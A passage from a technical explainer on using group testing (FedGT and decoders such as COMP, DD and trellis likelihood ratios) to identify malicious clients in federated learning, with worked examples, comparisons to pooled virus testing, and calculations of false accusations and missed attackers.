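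If j attackers in the same group push in the same direction, their shifts add up and the signal becomes jΔ/(σ√k). A group of 16 therefore needs four such attackers to stand out as much as one attacker tested alone. Attackers who push in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the group looking clean. But if all clients have equal weight, their shifts also cancel in the overall average, so they do no harm to the model in that direction.

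The measurement can add noise of its own, for instance because the validation set is small. If this noise has standard deviation s and is independent of the updates, the variance for a group is σ²/k + s², and the signal from one attacker is

Δ / √(kσ² + k²s²).

Enlarging the group reduces the benign variation in the average but leaves the measurement noise s unchanged. Once k exceeds σ²/s², measurement noise is the larger of the two, and the signal falls almost in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/√k. The table shows detection rates for Δ = 4σ, again with 5% of clean groups flagged. The last column adds measurement noise of s = σ/2.

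| Group size | One attacker | Two attackers | One attacker, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | – | 97% |
| 4 | 64% | 99% | 41% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% | 12% |

A larger validation set reduces s but not σ, which depends on how much the benign clients differ. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the part of s that comes from sampling.

These figures are only a guide to FedGT's test, because it compares clusters instead of applying a fixed threshold. Accuracy also may not change in proportion to the update. If a small shift in the model causes no extra misclassifications, an accuracy test can't detect the diluted attack.

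### Dilution in pooled virus tests

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in pooled samples. Nambiar and colleagues give an early formula for the probability that a pool of g samples tests positive when it contains at least one infected sample:

p / (1 − (1−p)^(g^d)).

Here p is the infection rate and d is the strength of dilution, from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the test never misses an infected pool. At d = 1 the probability of detecting one falls towards p as the pool grows. *Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* puts d at only 0.0455, based on one set of COVID-19 data. With that value and an infection rate of 5%, the formula gives a 94% chance of detecting an infected pool of four and 88% for a pool of 16. This loss is much smaller than in the calculation for model updates. But Nambiar and colleagues warn that the formula fits real measurements poorly.

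Wang, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, measured the effect on 1,648 swab samples, which they tested both individually and in pools. Pools of eight with at least one member that had tested positive alone gave a positive result 71.7% to 82.6% of the time, depending on the test. For pools of four, the range was 82.9% to 100%. Their laboratory's own test detected all ten pools of eight that contained two or more positive samples, but only 23 of the 36 that contained one. In every pool that any of the tests missed, the positive samples were all weakly positive. *Test Groups, Not Individuals*, a review of pooling methods, cites a study with a better result, which detected a single positive sample in pools of 32 with a false-negative rate of 10%.

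The comparison probably makes group tests on model updates look more reliable than they are. A healthy person's sample contains no virus, so adding it to a pool only dilutes the infected one. A benign update also dilutes the attack, but it adds its own variation, which the server can mistake for an attack. The comparison does hold well for the strength of the attack. A crude attack may still be detectable after averaging in a fairly large group, while subtle attacks are the first to become undetectable, just as the weakly positive samples were.

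*Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) finds that dilution causes a significant loss only when a single sample in the pool is positive. Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, therefore recommend pooling people who are likely to be infected together, such as members of a household. They prove that, under mild assumptions, Dorfman's procedure misses fewer infections with these pools than with random pools of the same size. An organiser who fears that a supplier's faulty scanners have corrupted several hospitals' data could likewise put those hospitals in one group, where their shifts would add up. However, hospitals that share all their groups cannot be told apart without the individual retests that Dorfman's procedure allows.

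Nambiar and colleagues adjust the detection threshold to the size of the pool, and a server that tests averaged updates must do the same. Suppose the server tests averages of four updates but keeps the single-update threshold of 1.645σ. Clean averages have a standard deviation of only σ/2, so this threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above their mean. Almost no clean group will exceed it, but the chance of detecting the attacker from the example falls from 64% to about 10%.

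### When the test breaks down

FedGT's test needs at least one clean group, because the cluster with the highest utility always tests negative, even if every group is contaminated. In the 15-client layout, attackers 4, 8 and 9 together contaminate all eight groups. Groups 1 and 8 contain two attackers each, and the other six contain one each. If the clustering works perfectly, those six groups have the higher utility and test negative, while groups 1 and 8 test positive. Each attacker then belongs to at least one negative group. A rule that accuses everyone who appears only in positive groups would therefore clear all three attackers and accuse clients 1 and 15, who are benign.

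With three attackers this is rare, since only three of the 455 possible sets contaminate every group in this layout. The risk grows with the number of attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues accept a risk of up to 20% when they choose a matrix, so they allow for five attackers among 15 clients. They also warn that FedGT will flag every client if all the tests are positive. The clustering test never marks every group positive, because it clears the least contaminated groups even when none is clean. An organiser could guard against this by requiring a minimum utility before any group tests negative, but would need to know how well a clean group should perform.

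The test also relies on benign clients behaving alike. In the dilution formula, a benign hospital whose unusual patients shift its update by Δ produces the same signal as an attacker. In Xhemrishi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with three or five attackers, the gap between FedGT and an ideal defence given the attackers' identities was wider when the data was divided unevenly among clients than when it was divided evenly. They attribute this to the test's reliance on similar benign behaviour, and call for a new test for heterogeneous data.

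The validation set also has to resemble the benign clients' data. In the experiments, it was a random sample of the full dataset, set aside before the rest went to the clients. A real organiser cannot draw such a sample, because the hospitals keep their records. If it asks them for examples, some may come from an attacker. If it uses public images, these may come from different scanners and patients. Even a random sample contains few examples of rare conditions. Two of the classes in ISIC2019 each make up about 1% of the images, so a set of 100 will contain roughly one image of each, and balanced accuracy gives that image as much weight as all the mole images combined.

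FLTrust, which scores each client's update by its agreement with a model that the server trains itself, also relies on a small clean dataset. *PoCQ* (2026) argues that a common validation set defeats the privacy goal of federated learning. The server can instead create artificial examples, as in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025). However, that method tests each client's model separately, and an attack that is visible in a single model may be too diluted to detect in a group aggregate.

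The clients could also run the tests. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients evaluate the combined model on their own data and send the server only the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Each hospital could likewise test all eight group aggregates and report eight losses, so the tests would cover many more patients than a set of 100 images. But malicious clients could report high losses for clean groups. The hospitals would also see group aggregates that FedGT shows only to the server.

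## How group results are turned into accusations

Once every group has tested positive or negative, the organiser needs a decoder, a rule that turns the results into a list of accused participants. Decoders differ mainly in how they treat participants whom the results neither clear nor prove malicious.

### Decoding error-free tests

The simplest decoder is combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit (COMP), the rule used above with disjunct matrices. It accuses everyone who appears only in positive groups. With error-free tests, COMP never misses an attacker, but it may also accuse benign participants if the layout is not disjunct for the number of attackers present.

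Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson (2013) proposed a stricter rule, definite defectives (DD), in *Group testing algorithms*. It starts with the same suspects, the participants who appear in no negative group. A positive group must contain an attacker, so if only one of its members is a suspect, that member must be malicious. The organiser accuses only these members. With error-free tests, DD makes no false accusations, but it can miss attackers.

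Suppose client 5, in the centre of the nine-client grid, is the only attacker. The middle row and middle column test positive, and the other four groups test negative. Each of the eight benign clients belongs to at least one negative group, so COMP clears them and accuses only client 5. DD also accuses only client 5, because it is the only suspect left in the middle row.

If clients 1 and 5 are the attackers, the top row, middle row, left column and middle column test positive. The negative bottom row clears clients 7, 8 and 9, and the negative right column also clears 3 and 6. COMP accuses the remaining clients, 1, 2, 4 and 5, although 2 and 4 are benign. DD accuses nobody, because each positive group still has two suspects.

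Seven different sets of attackers could have produced this pattern: clients 1 and 5, clients 2 and 4, any three of the four suspects, or all four. COMP accuses everyone who appears in at least one of these sets, and DD accuses only those who appear in all of them. Both rules work this way in any layout if the tests are error-free. Half of the 36 possible pairs of attackers in the grid cause this ambiguity because they lie in different rows and different columns. If the two attackers share a row or a column, both rules identify them exactly.

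An organiser who believes that attackers are rare can instead accuse the smallest set of clients that explains all the results. In the example, two sets are equally small, so the organiser has to guess, and a wrong guess misses both attackers and accuses two benign clients. In large populations, finding the smallest set can take too long. A faster approximation called SCOMP, also by Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson, starts with DD's accusations. It then accuses the suspect who belongs to the most positive groups with no accused member, and repeats this until every positive group has one. In the grid, it might first accuse client 1, which explains the top row and left column, and then client 5, who belongs to both remaining positive groups. If SCOMP started with client 2 instead, it would end with client 4.

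In the 15-client layout above, COMP accuses an average of one benign client when there is a single attacker, placed at random. DD accuses no benign clients and finds the attacker in 14 of the 15 possible cases, failing only when the attacker is client 8. Each of client 8's four groups has a member that belongs to no other group (clients 1, 12, 14 and 15), so these four clients are in no negative group that could clear them. COMP therefore accuses all five clients, and DD accuses none. The smallest set of attackers that explains the results is client 8 alone, which is correct here but would miss client 12 if both were attackers. Aldridge and colleagues call an attacker masked if each of its groups contains another attacker. The results are then the same whether or not the masked participant is malicious, so no decoder can prove its guilt.

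They also calculate how many randomly chosen groups each rule needs to find the exact set of attackers with high probability in a very large population. For k attackers among n participants, COMP needs about

e × k × ln n

groups, where e is 2.718. DD needs e × k × ln(n/k) or e × k × ln k, whichever is larger. With 10 attackers among 500 participants, the formulas give about 169 groups for COMP and 106 for DD. In simulations of that size, COMP did clearly worse than the other rules. SCOMP came close to the smallest explanation, and DD was not far behind. Neither COMP nor DD requires the organiser to know the number of attackers.

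### Allowing for wrong results

COMP and DD lose their guarantees when tests can be wrong. Suppose client 5 is the only attacker in the grid, but the middle row tests negative by mistake. COMP then clears every client, including client 5. The organiser can tell from the positive middle column that some test was wrong, but not which one.

A false positive may not produce such a contradiction. If the top row wrongly tests positive along with client 5's two groups, client 2 is the only suspect in the top row, so DD accuses clients 2 and 5. The results are the same as they would be if both clients were malicious.

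One remedy is to require more than one result before clearing or accusing anyone. *Improved bounds for noisy group testing with constant tests per item* (2020) analyses such rules for designs in which every participant belongs to the same number of groups. In the noisy version of COMP, the organiser clears a participant only if the number of its negative groups reaches a threshold, which is equivalent to accusing everyone with enough positive groups. The noisy version of DD adds a second threshold and accuses a participant only if it is the sole remaining suspect in enough positive groups. When both thresholds are one, these are the original rules. *Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) also extends DD to tests with errors.

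Suppose every participant belongs to ten groups and 5% of the results are wrong. COMP clears an attacker after a single false negative, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Requiring two negative groups to clear someone lowers the probability to 9%, but benign participants with only one negative group then remain under suspicion.

Such thresholds are hard to use in small layouts because each client belongs to few groups. In the grid, each client belongs to only two, so if an organiser required two negative results to clear a client, a lone attacker in the centre would lead to five accusations, four of them false. In the 15-client layout, five clients belong to only one group and could never get two negative results. A count also leaves out who else is in a positive group. A positive result is much stronger evidence against a client if the other members are probably benign than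 if one of them is already a leading suspect.

### Likelihood ratios

Xhemrishi and colleagues take the other members into account by calculating probabilities. For each client i, they compare how likely the full list of test results t would be if the client were benign and if it were malicious:

L = log( Pr(t | i is benign) / Pr(t | i is malicious) ).

This is the log-likelihood ratio, L. It is positive if the results are evidence of innocence, negative if they are evidence of guilt, and zero if they are evidence of neither. The probability that the client is malicious also depends on how common attackers are. If their prevalence is δ, adding log((1−δ)/δ) to L gives the log odds that the client is benign, given the results.

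Calculating these probabilities requires a model of test errors. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that each result is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and that false positives and false negatives are equally likely. They set p to 0.05.

To check every possible set of attackers among n clients, the server would have to work through 2^n sets, or 32,768 for 15 clients and more than a billion for 30. Many of these sets contaminate the same groups and would therefore produce the same results with the same probability. The server can therefore shorten the calculation with a trellis, a diagram that adds clients one at a time and records only which groups are contaminated so far. Each pattern of contaminated groups is a state, and two lines lead from it, one for a benign next client and one for a malicious one.

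Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate the trellis with five clients in two groups. Group A contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group B contains clients 2, 3 and 5. To extend their example, suppose that the prevalence is 20% and that A tests positive and B tests negative.

The forward pass calculates the probability of each state before considering the test results. At the start, neither group is contaminated. Client 1 belongs only to A, so with probability 0.2 it moves the trellis to the state "only A". Client 2 belongs to both groups, so if it is malicious, both become contaminated. The remaining clients work the same way:

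| After client | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.304 |

The backward pass starts with the probability of the observed test results under each possible final state. If only A is contaminated, both tests were right, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If neither or both groups are contaminated, one test was wrong, which has probability 0.0475. If only B is contaminated, both were wrong, which has probability 0.0025. The server then works back to find the probability of the observed results from each earlier state. For instance, if only A is contaminated after client 4, client 5 either leaves the state unchanged, with probability 0.8, or contaminates B as well, with probability 0.2. The probability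 of the observed results is therefore 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.7315.

| After client | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 4 | 0.0385 | 0.7315 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | 0.1771 | 0.7315 | 0.0115 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 0.1440 | 0.5947 | – | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.1247 | 0.4853 | – | – |

To assess a client, the server looks at every line in the trellis that represents it. For each line, it multiplies the forward value of the state where the line begins, the probability of the line itself (0.8 for benign, 0.2 for malicious), and the backward value of the state where it ends. It then adds up the products for benign and for malicious separately. For client 1 there is one line of each kind:

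- benign: 1 × 0.8 × 0.1247 = 0.0997
- malicious: 1 × 0.2 × 0.4853 = 0.0971

The probability that client 1 is malicious is therefore 0.0971 / (0.0997 + 0.0971), or 49%. The same calculation gives 49% for client 4, 5% for client 2, and 2.5% each for clients 3 and 5.

COMP would accuse clients 1 and 4, and DD would accuse nobody. The probabilities show how weak the case is against each client. No decoder could separate clients 1 and 4, because both belong only to group A. Client 2 is about twice as suspect as clients 3 and 5, although all three belong to the negative group, because client 2 could also have caused A's positive result. If both groups had tested positive, COMP would accuse all five clients and DD would again accuse nobody. The trellis would give client 2 a probability of 62% and each of the others 32%.

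The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the error model. Xhemrishi and colleagues set the error rate p to 0.05 arbitrarily because the true rate is hard to estimate, and the rates they measured were sometimes much higher. They found that the exact value matters little. For one of their two decision rules, they averaged the rates of missed attackers and false accusations. With up to three attackers, this average stayed the same to two decimal places for values of p up to 0.2, and with four or five it differed by at most 0.01.

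The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend when data are heterogeneous. Suppose client 4 in the 15-client layout is a benign hospital with very unusual patients, and all three of its groups test positive as a result. Under the model, the probability of three such false positives is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The same results are much more likely if client 4 is malicious, so the decoder will almost certainly classify the hospital as malicious. Testing a benign client in several groups helps protect it against unrelated errors, but not against errors that its own data cause.

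### FedGT's two decision rules

The server still has to decide how many clients to accuse, and it doesn't know the prevalence that the trellis requires. FedGT estimates the number of attackers from the number of groups that test negative. For each possible number of attackers, from zero to the most that the layout allows for, the server calculates the probability that randomly placed attackers would leave exactly as many groups uncontaminated as tested negative. It then chooses the number of attackers for which this probability is highest.

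In the 15-client layout, four negative groups have a probability of 7% with one attacker, 37% with two, 23% with three and 5% with four, so the estimate is two. The full list is short:

| Negative groups | Estimated attackers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 0 or 1 | 5 |

Even with error-free tests, this estimate is right 93% of the time for one attacker but only 37% for two and 35% for three. Different attackers contaminate different numbers of groups, so the count of negative groups depends on who the attackers are as well as how many there are. Test errors cause further mistakes. If clients 8 and 12 are the attackers, four groups are clean, and error-free tests give the correct estimate of two. One false positive would raise the estimate to three, and one false negative would lower it to one.

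Dividing the estimate by the number of clients gives the prevalence for the trellis. If the estimate is zero, FedGT skips the decoding and accuses nobody. Otherwise, it uses one of two rules:

- FedGT-n̂m accuses exactly as many clients as the estimate, choosing those most likely to be malicious. The symbol n̂m stands for the estimated number of attackers.
- FedGT-Δ accuses every client whose log-likelihood ratio L is below a threshold Δ, however many there are. A higher threshold means more false accusations and fewer missed attackers, and the organiser sets it before the tests.

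Xhemrishi and colleagues define FedGT-Δ with a threshold above zero. A client is accused unless the test results are more likely if it is benign than if it is malicious, by a factor that depends on the threshold. A client about whom the tests reveal nothing is therefore accused, because its L is zero, which is below the threshold.

The two rules can produce quite different lists. If clients 8 and 12 are again the attackers and there are no test errors, the trellis gives client 8 a probability of about 99% of being malicious. Clients 1, 12, 14 and 15 each get about 14%, hardly more than the assumed prevalence of two in 15, because client 8 alone explains all of their positive results.

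FedGT-n̂m accuses client 8 and whichever of the other four clients has the highest probability. Those four probabilities differ by far less than one percentage point, so the second accusation is practically a guess. If client 8 were the only attacker, four groups would still test negative and the estimated number of attackers would still be two, so the rule would certainly accuse a benign client.

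FedGT-Δ accuses all five with any threshold above zero, because the results are very slight evidence of guilt for clients 1, 12, 14 and 15. It catches both attackers but falsely accuses three other clients. This agrees with Xhemrishi and colleagues' description of FedGT-Δ as the rule that tolerates more false accusations to miss fewer attackers.

### The limit of exact decoding

A trellis grows in proportion to the number of clients, but each additional group can double the number of states. Eight groups have up to 256 possible patterns of contamination and 12 have up to 4,096, which a computer can handle easily, but 40 have up to about 1.1 trillion. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore consider their exact decoder impractical for systems with thousands of devices and suggest belief propagation as a possible substitute in future work.

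Belief propagation processes each group separately instead of listing the patterns of contamination across all groups. For each member, it calculates how much the group's result changes the odds that the member is malicious, given the current estimates for the other members. It then uses the new odds in the member's other groups and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

In the five-client example, client 2 starts with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Group A's positive result has a probability of 0.95 if client 2 is malicious. If client 2 is benign, at least one of clients 1 and 4 is malicious with probability 0.36, so a positive result has a probability of 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.374. The result multiplies client 2's odds by 0.95/0.374, or 2.54. By the same reasoning, group B's negative result multiplies them by 0.05/0.626, or 0.080. The final odds are 0.25 × 2.54 × 0.080 =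 0.051, or a probability of about 5%, as in the trellis.

The two methods agree here because client 2 is the only link between the groups. The 15-client layout contains loops. For example, client 2 links groups 1 and 2, client 3 links groups 2 and 3, and client 4 links groups 3 and 1. Evidence from one group can travel around such a loop and return to that group, so belief propagation may count it more than once. The probabilities are then only approximate, and with few groups there is no reason to prefer them to the exact ones.

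### Clients who lie about test results

If clients run the tests, some wrong results may be deliberate. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which clients do the testing. The server randomly divides the updates into groups, averages each group into a model, and sends each model to several clients whose own updates it doesn't include. The clients test the models on their own data and report, for each class, only whether the model classifies it correctly. If they could report the number of correct classifications, a single attacker could outweigh honest clients by claiming an enormous number for a poisoned model. The server counts the yes-or-no reports as votes and gives suspicious models less weight in the average, but it doesn't try to identify the attackers.

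Zhang, Shu and Jia (2022), in *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning*, addressed the false reports with group testing, using COMP to improve detection. The attackers in their experiments planted semantic backdoors, which make the model misclassify images that have a certain natural feature, so nobody has to add a mark to the images. They report that the scheme was effective with 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST. They conclude that it tolerates a higher proportion of attackers, but these percentages do not show how many benign clients an organiser would accuse.

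COMP is sensitive to lies if each result depends on one client's report. An attacker who calls a contaminated group clean clears all its members, including any accomplices, and one who calls a clean group contaminated keeps benign clients under suspicion. Voting reduces this risk. Suppose that five randomly chosen clients test each group, the majority decides, and honest clients are always right. If 20% of all clients lie, they will outvote the honest ones in about 6% of the groups, and if 25% lie, in about 10%. But attackers who know the groups can report honestly on most of them and lie only about those that contain an accomplice, whom COMP will clear after a single wrong negative result.

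## How group size and threshold set the number of false accusations

Suppose an organiser assigns 100 participants to groups at random, and each participant is malicious with probability p = 5%. On average, five are malicious and 95 are benign. The number of benign participants the organiser accuses depends on group size, the number of groups each participant joins, and the number of positive results needed for an accusation.

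### One group for each participant

In the simplest design, every participant belongs to one group of size k, the tests make no errors, and the organiser accuses all members of every positive group. A benign participant escapes only if the other k − 1 members are benign too, which has probability (1−p)^(k−1). The probability of a false accusation is therefore

q = 1 − (1−p)^(k−1).

With groups of five, the chance q that a benign participant shares a group with at least one attacker is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Across the 95 benign participants, that gives an average of 17.6 false accusations, against five correct ones. With groups of 20, q rises to 62%, and the organiser accuses an average of 59 benign participants to catch the same five attackers.

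### Several groups for each participant

The organiser can divide the participants at random r times, so that each belongs to r groups, and accuse only those whose groups are all positive. *A Note on Double Pooling Tests* (Broder and Kumar, 2020) gives an example with two divisions of 1,000 patients, 11 of them infected, into pools of 23. Each division puts at most 11 × 22 = 242 healthy patients, or about 24% of them, in a positive pool. Only about 24% of those are also in a positive pool in the other division, so fewer than 57 healthy patients remain under suspicion.

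A benign participant is accused with probability about q^r. For groups of five (k = 5) and r = 3, that is 0.185³, or 0.6%. The number of tests is 100r/k, which is 60 in this case.

| Group size | q | False accusations, one group each | False accusations, three groups each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 17.6 (20 tests) | 0.6 (60 tests) |
| 10 | 37% | 35.1 (10 tests) | 4.8 (30 tests) |
| 20 | 62% | 59.2 (5 tests) | 22.9 (15 tests) |

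Raising q to the power r treats a participant's groups as independent, but Broder and Kumar call them only "quasi-independent". Aldridge (2020), in *Conservative two-stage group testing in the linear regime*, shows that independence is exact when the number of attackers is fixed and each division is a fresh random one. With exactly five attackers, the probability of a false accusation is 0.68%. The probability is higher if the number of attackers varies by chance, because an unusually large number of attackers makes all three groups more likely to be contaminated at once. When each participant is malicious independently with probability 5%, it is exactly 0.96%, which gives 0.9 false accusations on average instead of 0.6.

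Small groups give fewer false accusations in the table partly because they use more tests. When the number of tests is fixed at 60, groups of ten (with each participant in six groups) give only 0.24 false accusations, and groups of 20 (with each participant in twelve) give 0.32. In Aldridge's analysis for rare infections, the best group size is about 0.69/p, where p is the prevalence, or 14 at a prevalence of 5%. About half the groups are then contaminated, which makes each result as informative as possible. But participants must take part in many more secure aggregations. The calculation also assumes error-free tests, whereas dilution makes tests on larger groups less reliable.

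### Adding test errors

Suppose each participant is again in three groups of five, but 5% of contaminated groups test negative and 5% of clean groups test positive. Before accusing a participant, the organiser can require all three of their groups to test positive, or only two.

For a benign participant:

1. A given group contains an attacker with probability 0.185 and is clean with probability 0.815.
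2. It therefore tests positive with probability 0.185 × 0.95 + 0.815 × 0.05 = 0.217.
3. All three groups test positive with probability 0.217³ = 0.0102. Multiplied by 95, this gives 0.97 false accusations.
4. Exactly two test positive with probability 3 × 0.217² × 0.783 = 0.1106. Adding the 0.0102 for all three gives 0.1208, or 11.5 false accusations.

An attacker contaminates all three of its groups, and each tests positive with probability 0.95. All three test positive with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so requiring three positives misses 14.3% of attackers, or on average 0.71 out of five. Requiring two positives misses an attacker only if at least two of its tests fail. This happens with probability 3 × 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05³ = 0.00725, so on average 0.04 out of five attackers are missed.

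The lower threshold saves about two-thirds of an attacker on average and costs more than ten additional false accusations.

Using more groups can reduce both false accusations and missed attackers. If each participant belongs to five groups of five and the organiser accuses only those with at least four positive tests, it makes 0.87 false accusations and misses 0.11 attackers on average. This takes 100 tests. Testing each participant alone, with the same 5% error rates, would also take 100 tests but would average 4.75 false accusations and 0.25 missed attackers.

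De La Cruz Cabrera and Alsehibani (2023), in *Statistical modeling and evaluation of the impact of multiplicity classification thresholds*, found the same advantage in simulations with 25 people, each in five pools of five. When the tests were 90% accurate, requiring four positive pools gave fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than individual tests, up to a prevalence of about 10%. With 99% accurate tests, this held only up to about 5%. They assumed that a test is as accurate on a pool as on a single sample. This assumption fails for model updates because pooling dilutes a malicious update, so an organiser should not expect group tests of updates to outperform individual tests.

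### How prevalence changes the result

Attackers cause false accusations by contaminating the groups of benign participants, so the false-positive rate rises with prevalence, unlike the rate for individual tests. The next table shows the same calculation for other prevalences, again per 100 participants, with each participant in three groups of five and a 5% test error rate. The percentages in brackets are the share of all accusations that are false.

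| Prevalence | False accusations, three positives required | False accusations, two positives required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 (15%) | 0.8 (89%) |
| 1% | 0.06 (7%) | 2.0 (67%) |
| 5% | 1.0 (18%) | 11.5 (70%) |
| 10% | 4.2 (33%) | 26.5 (73%) |
| 20% | 15.7 (48%) | 49.7 (71%) |

When prevalence doubles from 5% to 10%, the stricter rule makes four times as many false accusations. The share of false accusations is also high when attackers are very rare. At 0.1% prevalence, though, most false accusations come from test errors alone, because nearly all groups are clean. At every prevalence, the stricter rule misses 14.3% of attackers and the other rule misses 0.7%.

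A threshold that works well at one prevalence can fail at another. In De La Cruz Cabrera and Alsehibani's simulations with 90% accurate tests, a threshold of three caught practically every infected person at a prevalence of 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. At a prevalence of 10%, catching them all required a threshold of two, and the false-positive rate was 66%.

Benign participants with very unusual data have much the same effect as additional attackers. Suppose there are five attackers, and five of the 95 benign participants make their groups test positive as often as an attacker would. The other 90 then have the false-positive rate for a prevalence of 10%, so the stricter rule falsely accuses 4.2 of them on average. It also accuses 86% of the five unusual participants, or 4.3 on average. The total is 8.5 false accusations instead of one, with the same number of attackers.

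### When every group is contaminated

COMP accuses every participant who appears only in positive groups. If every group contains an attacker and the tests are right, it accuses all participants. Xhemrishi and colleagues give the resulting false-alarm rate as (n − n_m)/n, where n is the number of clients and n_m the number of attackers. This is the highest possible rate, because COMP has accused every benign client.

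In the running case with disjoint groups of five, it takes at least 20 attackers to contaminate every group, since there are 20 groups. With five groups of 20, five attackers have only a 4% chance of contaminating every group, but ten attackers have a 57% chance. Additional random groups help little once nearly all groups are contaminated. At a prevalence of 20% and a group size of 20, q is 98.6%, and q^r is still 86% even with ten groups for each participant.

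Xhemrishi and colleagues limit this risk to 20% when they choose a layout. The layout with eight groups of four stays within that limit for up to five randomly placed attackers among 15 clients, and the layout with 12 groups of six does so for up to eight among 30.

For the 15-client layout above, one can count all the sets of attackers. The last column gives the average number of benign clients that COMP accuses when the tests make no errors.

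| Attackers | Chance that every group is contaminated | Benign clients accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 of 14 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.1 of 13 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.3 of 12 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 4.5 of 11 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 5.5 of 10 |
| 6 | 40.0% | 6.2 of 9 |

Five attackers are just within the limit that keeps complete collapse unlikely, and a sixth would double the risk. But even with five attackers and no test errors, COMP would accuse more than half of the benign clients on average. FedGT's decoders can produce shorter lists of accused clients, but they are limited to the same eight test results.

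Five attackers among 15 clients is a prevalence of 33%, which is very high for group testing. Aldridge found that, for large populations and error-free tests, none of several two-stage schemes needed fewer tests than individual testing above a prevalence of 30.7%, and that no group testing method can need fewer above 38.2%. An organiser who is not allowed to test individuals has to use groups anyway, but can expect to learn little from them at such prevalences.

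The number of attackers can also exceed what the layout supports. *Combinatorial group testing for efficient scaling across biological applications* calculates this risk from the binomial distribution. For 15 clients and a limit of five attackers, the risk is 0.2% at a prevalence of 10%, 6% at 20% and 28% at 30%. According to *Effective matrix designs for COVID-19 group testing*, the decoder may add false positives if the limit is exceeded, but it does not create false negatives. This applies to rules like COMP with error-free tests. An organiser who gets an unexpectedly long list of suspects should therefore consider whether the layout is overloaded before removing anyone.

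### Choosing between the two errors

For FedGT-Δ, Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the threshold Δ on the log-likelihood ratio before training, by simulating error-free tests with a known number of randomly placed attackers. For each number the layout supports, they look for the Δ that minimises the average of

β × (missed attackers / n) + (1 − β) × (false accusations / n).

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher β gives more importance to missed attackers. During training, the server uses the Δ that corresponds to its estimate of the number of attackers.

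Because the log odds from the trellis include a term for the prevalence δ, the server must add the same term to the threshold:

Λ = Δ + log((1−δ)/δ).

The server accuses every client whose log odds of being benign are below Λ. If it estimates two attackers among 15 clients, δ is 2/15 and the prevalence term is log 6.5, or 1.87. With Δ just above zero, the server accuses a client unless the odds that it is benign exceed 6.5 to 1, so a 13.3% probability of being malicious is enough. With Δ = 1, about 5% is enough. If the server instead estimates five attackers, the prevalence term falls to 0.69, and with Δ just above zero the probability has to reach 33%.

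The default is β = 0.5, so a missed attacker counts as much as a false accusation, and accusing a client reduces the expected loss only if the client is more likely to be malicious than benign. More generally, accusing a client has an expected loss of (1 − β) times the probability that the client is benign, and clearing the client has an expected loss of β times the probability that it is malicious. Accusing is therefore better when the probability that the client is malicious exceeds 1 − β. But FedGT-Δ, which is defined with Δ above zero, accuses clients at much lower probabilities whenever the estimated prevalence is low. In the earlier example with clients 8 and 12 as attackers, a 50% cutoff would accuse only client 8, whereas FedGT-Δ accuses five clients.

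In the running case at 5% prevalence, requiring two positives instead of three is worthwhile only if a missed attacker is more than about 15 times as bad as a false accusation (β above about 0.94). At β = 0.5, requiring two positives is worse than accusing nobody, because it leads to 11.5 errors on average instead of five.

Xhemrishi and colleagues recommend a β above 0.5 against a powerful attack, where even one remaining attacker could ruin the model, and a β below 0.5 when data are heterogeneous, to avoid penalising clients whose data are correct but unique. They used 0.5 in all their experiments because they assumed no prior knowledge of the attack or the data, although they expected tuning β could improve results on the skin images.

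The harm from each error can also be estimated from the model's accuracy. In Malkani's skin-image data, expelling the largest centre raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points if it was attacking and lowered it by 10.6 if it was honest. Expelling it therefore improves expected accuracy only if the probability that it is malicious is above 10.6/(8.5 + 10.6), or 55%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.45. Including the harm to the expelled hospital and its patients would lower β further. Using a single β for all clients is a simplification, because losing a small centre with ordinary data lowers accuracy much less.

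### Retesting suspects before removing them

De La Cruz Cabrera and Alsehibani consider false negatives more dangerous than false positives in medicine, partly because further tests can correct a false positive. If an organiser removes clients immediately after one round of group tests, no further test can correct a false accusation. With a second stage of testing, the first could use a low threshold, because the clients it flagged would only be suspects.

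Aldridge studies a strict form of two-stage testing, in which the first stage can only clear people and everyone else needs an individual test, even someone whom the group results already prove to be infected. Such a proof can depend on a long chain of other results, so occasional errors can undermine it, and it may not convince a doctor or patient. A hospital facing expulsion from distributed training could raise the same objection.

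With error-free tests, the expected total for n participants is

n × (r/k + p + (1−p)q^r).

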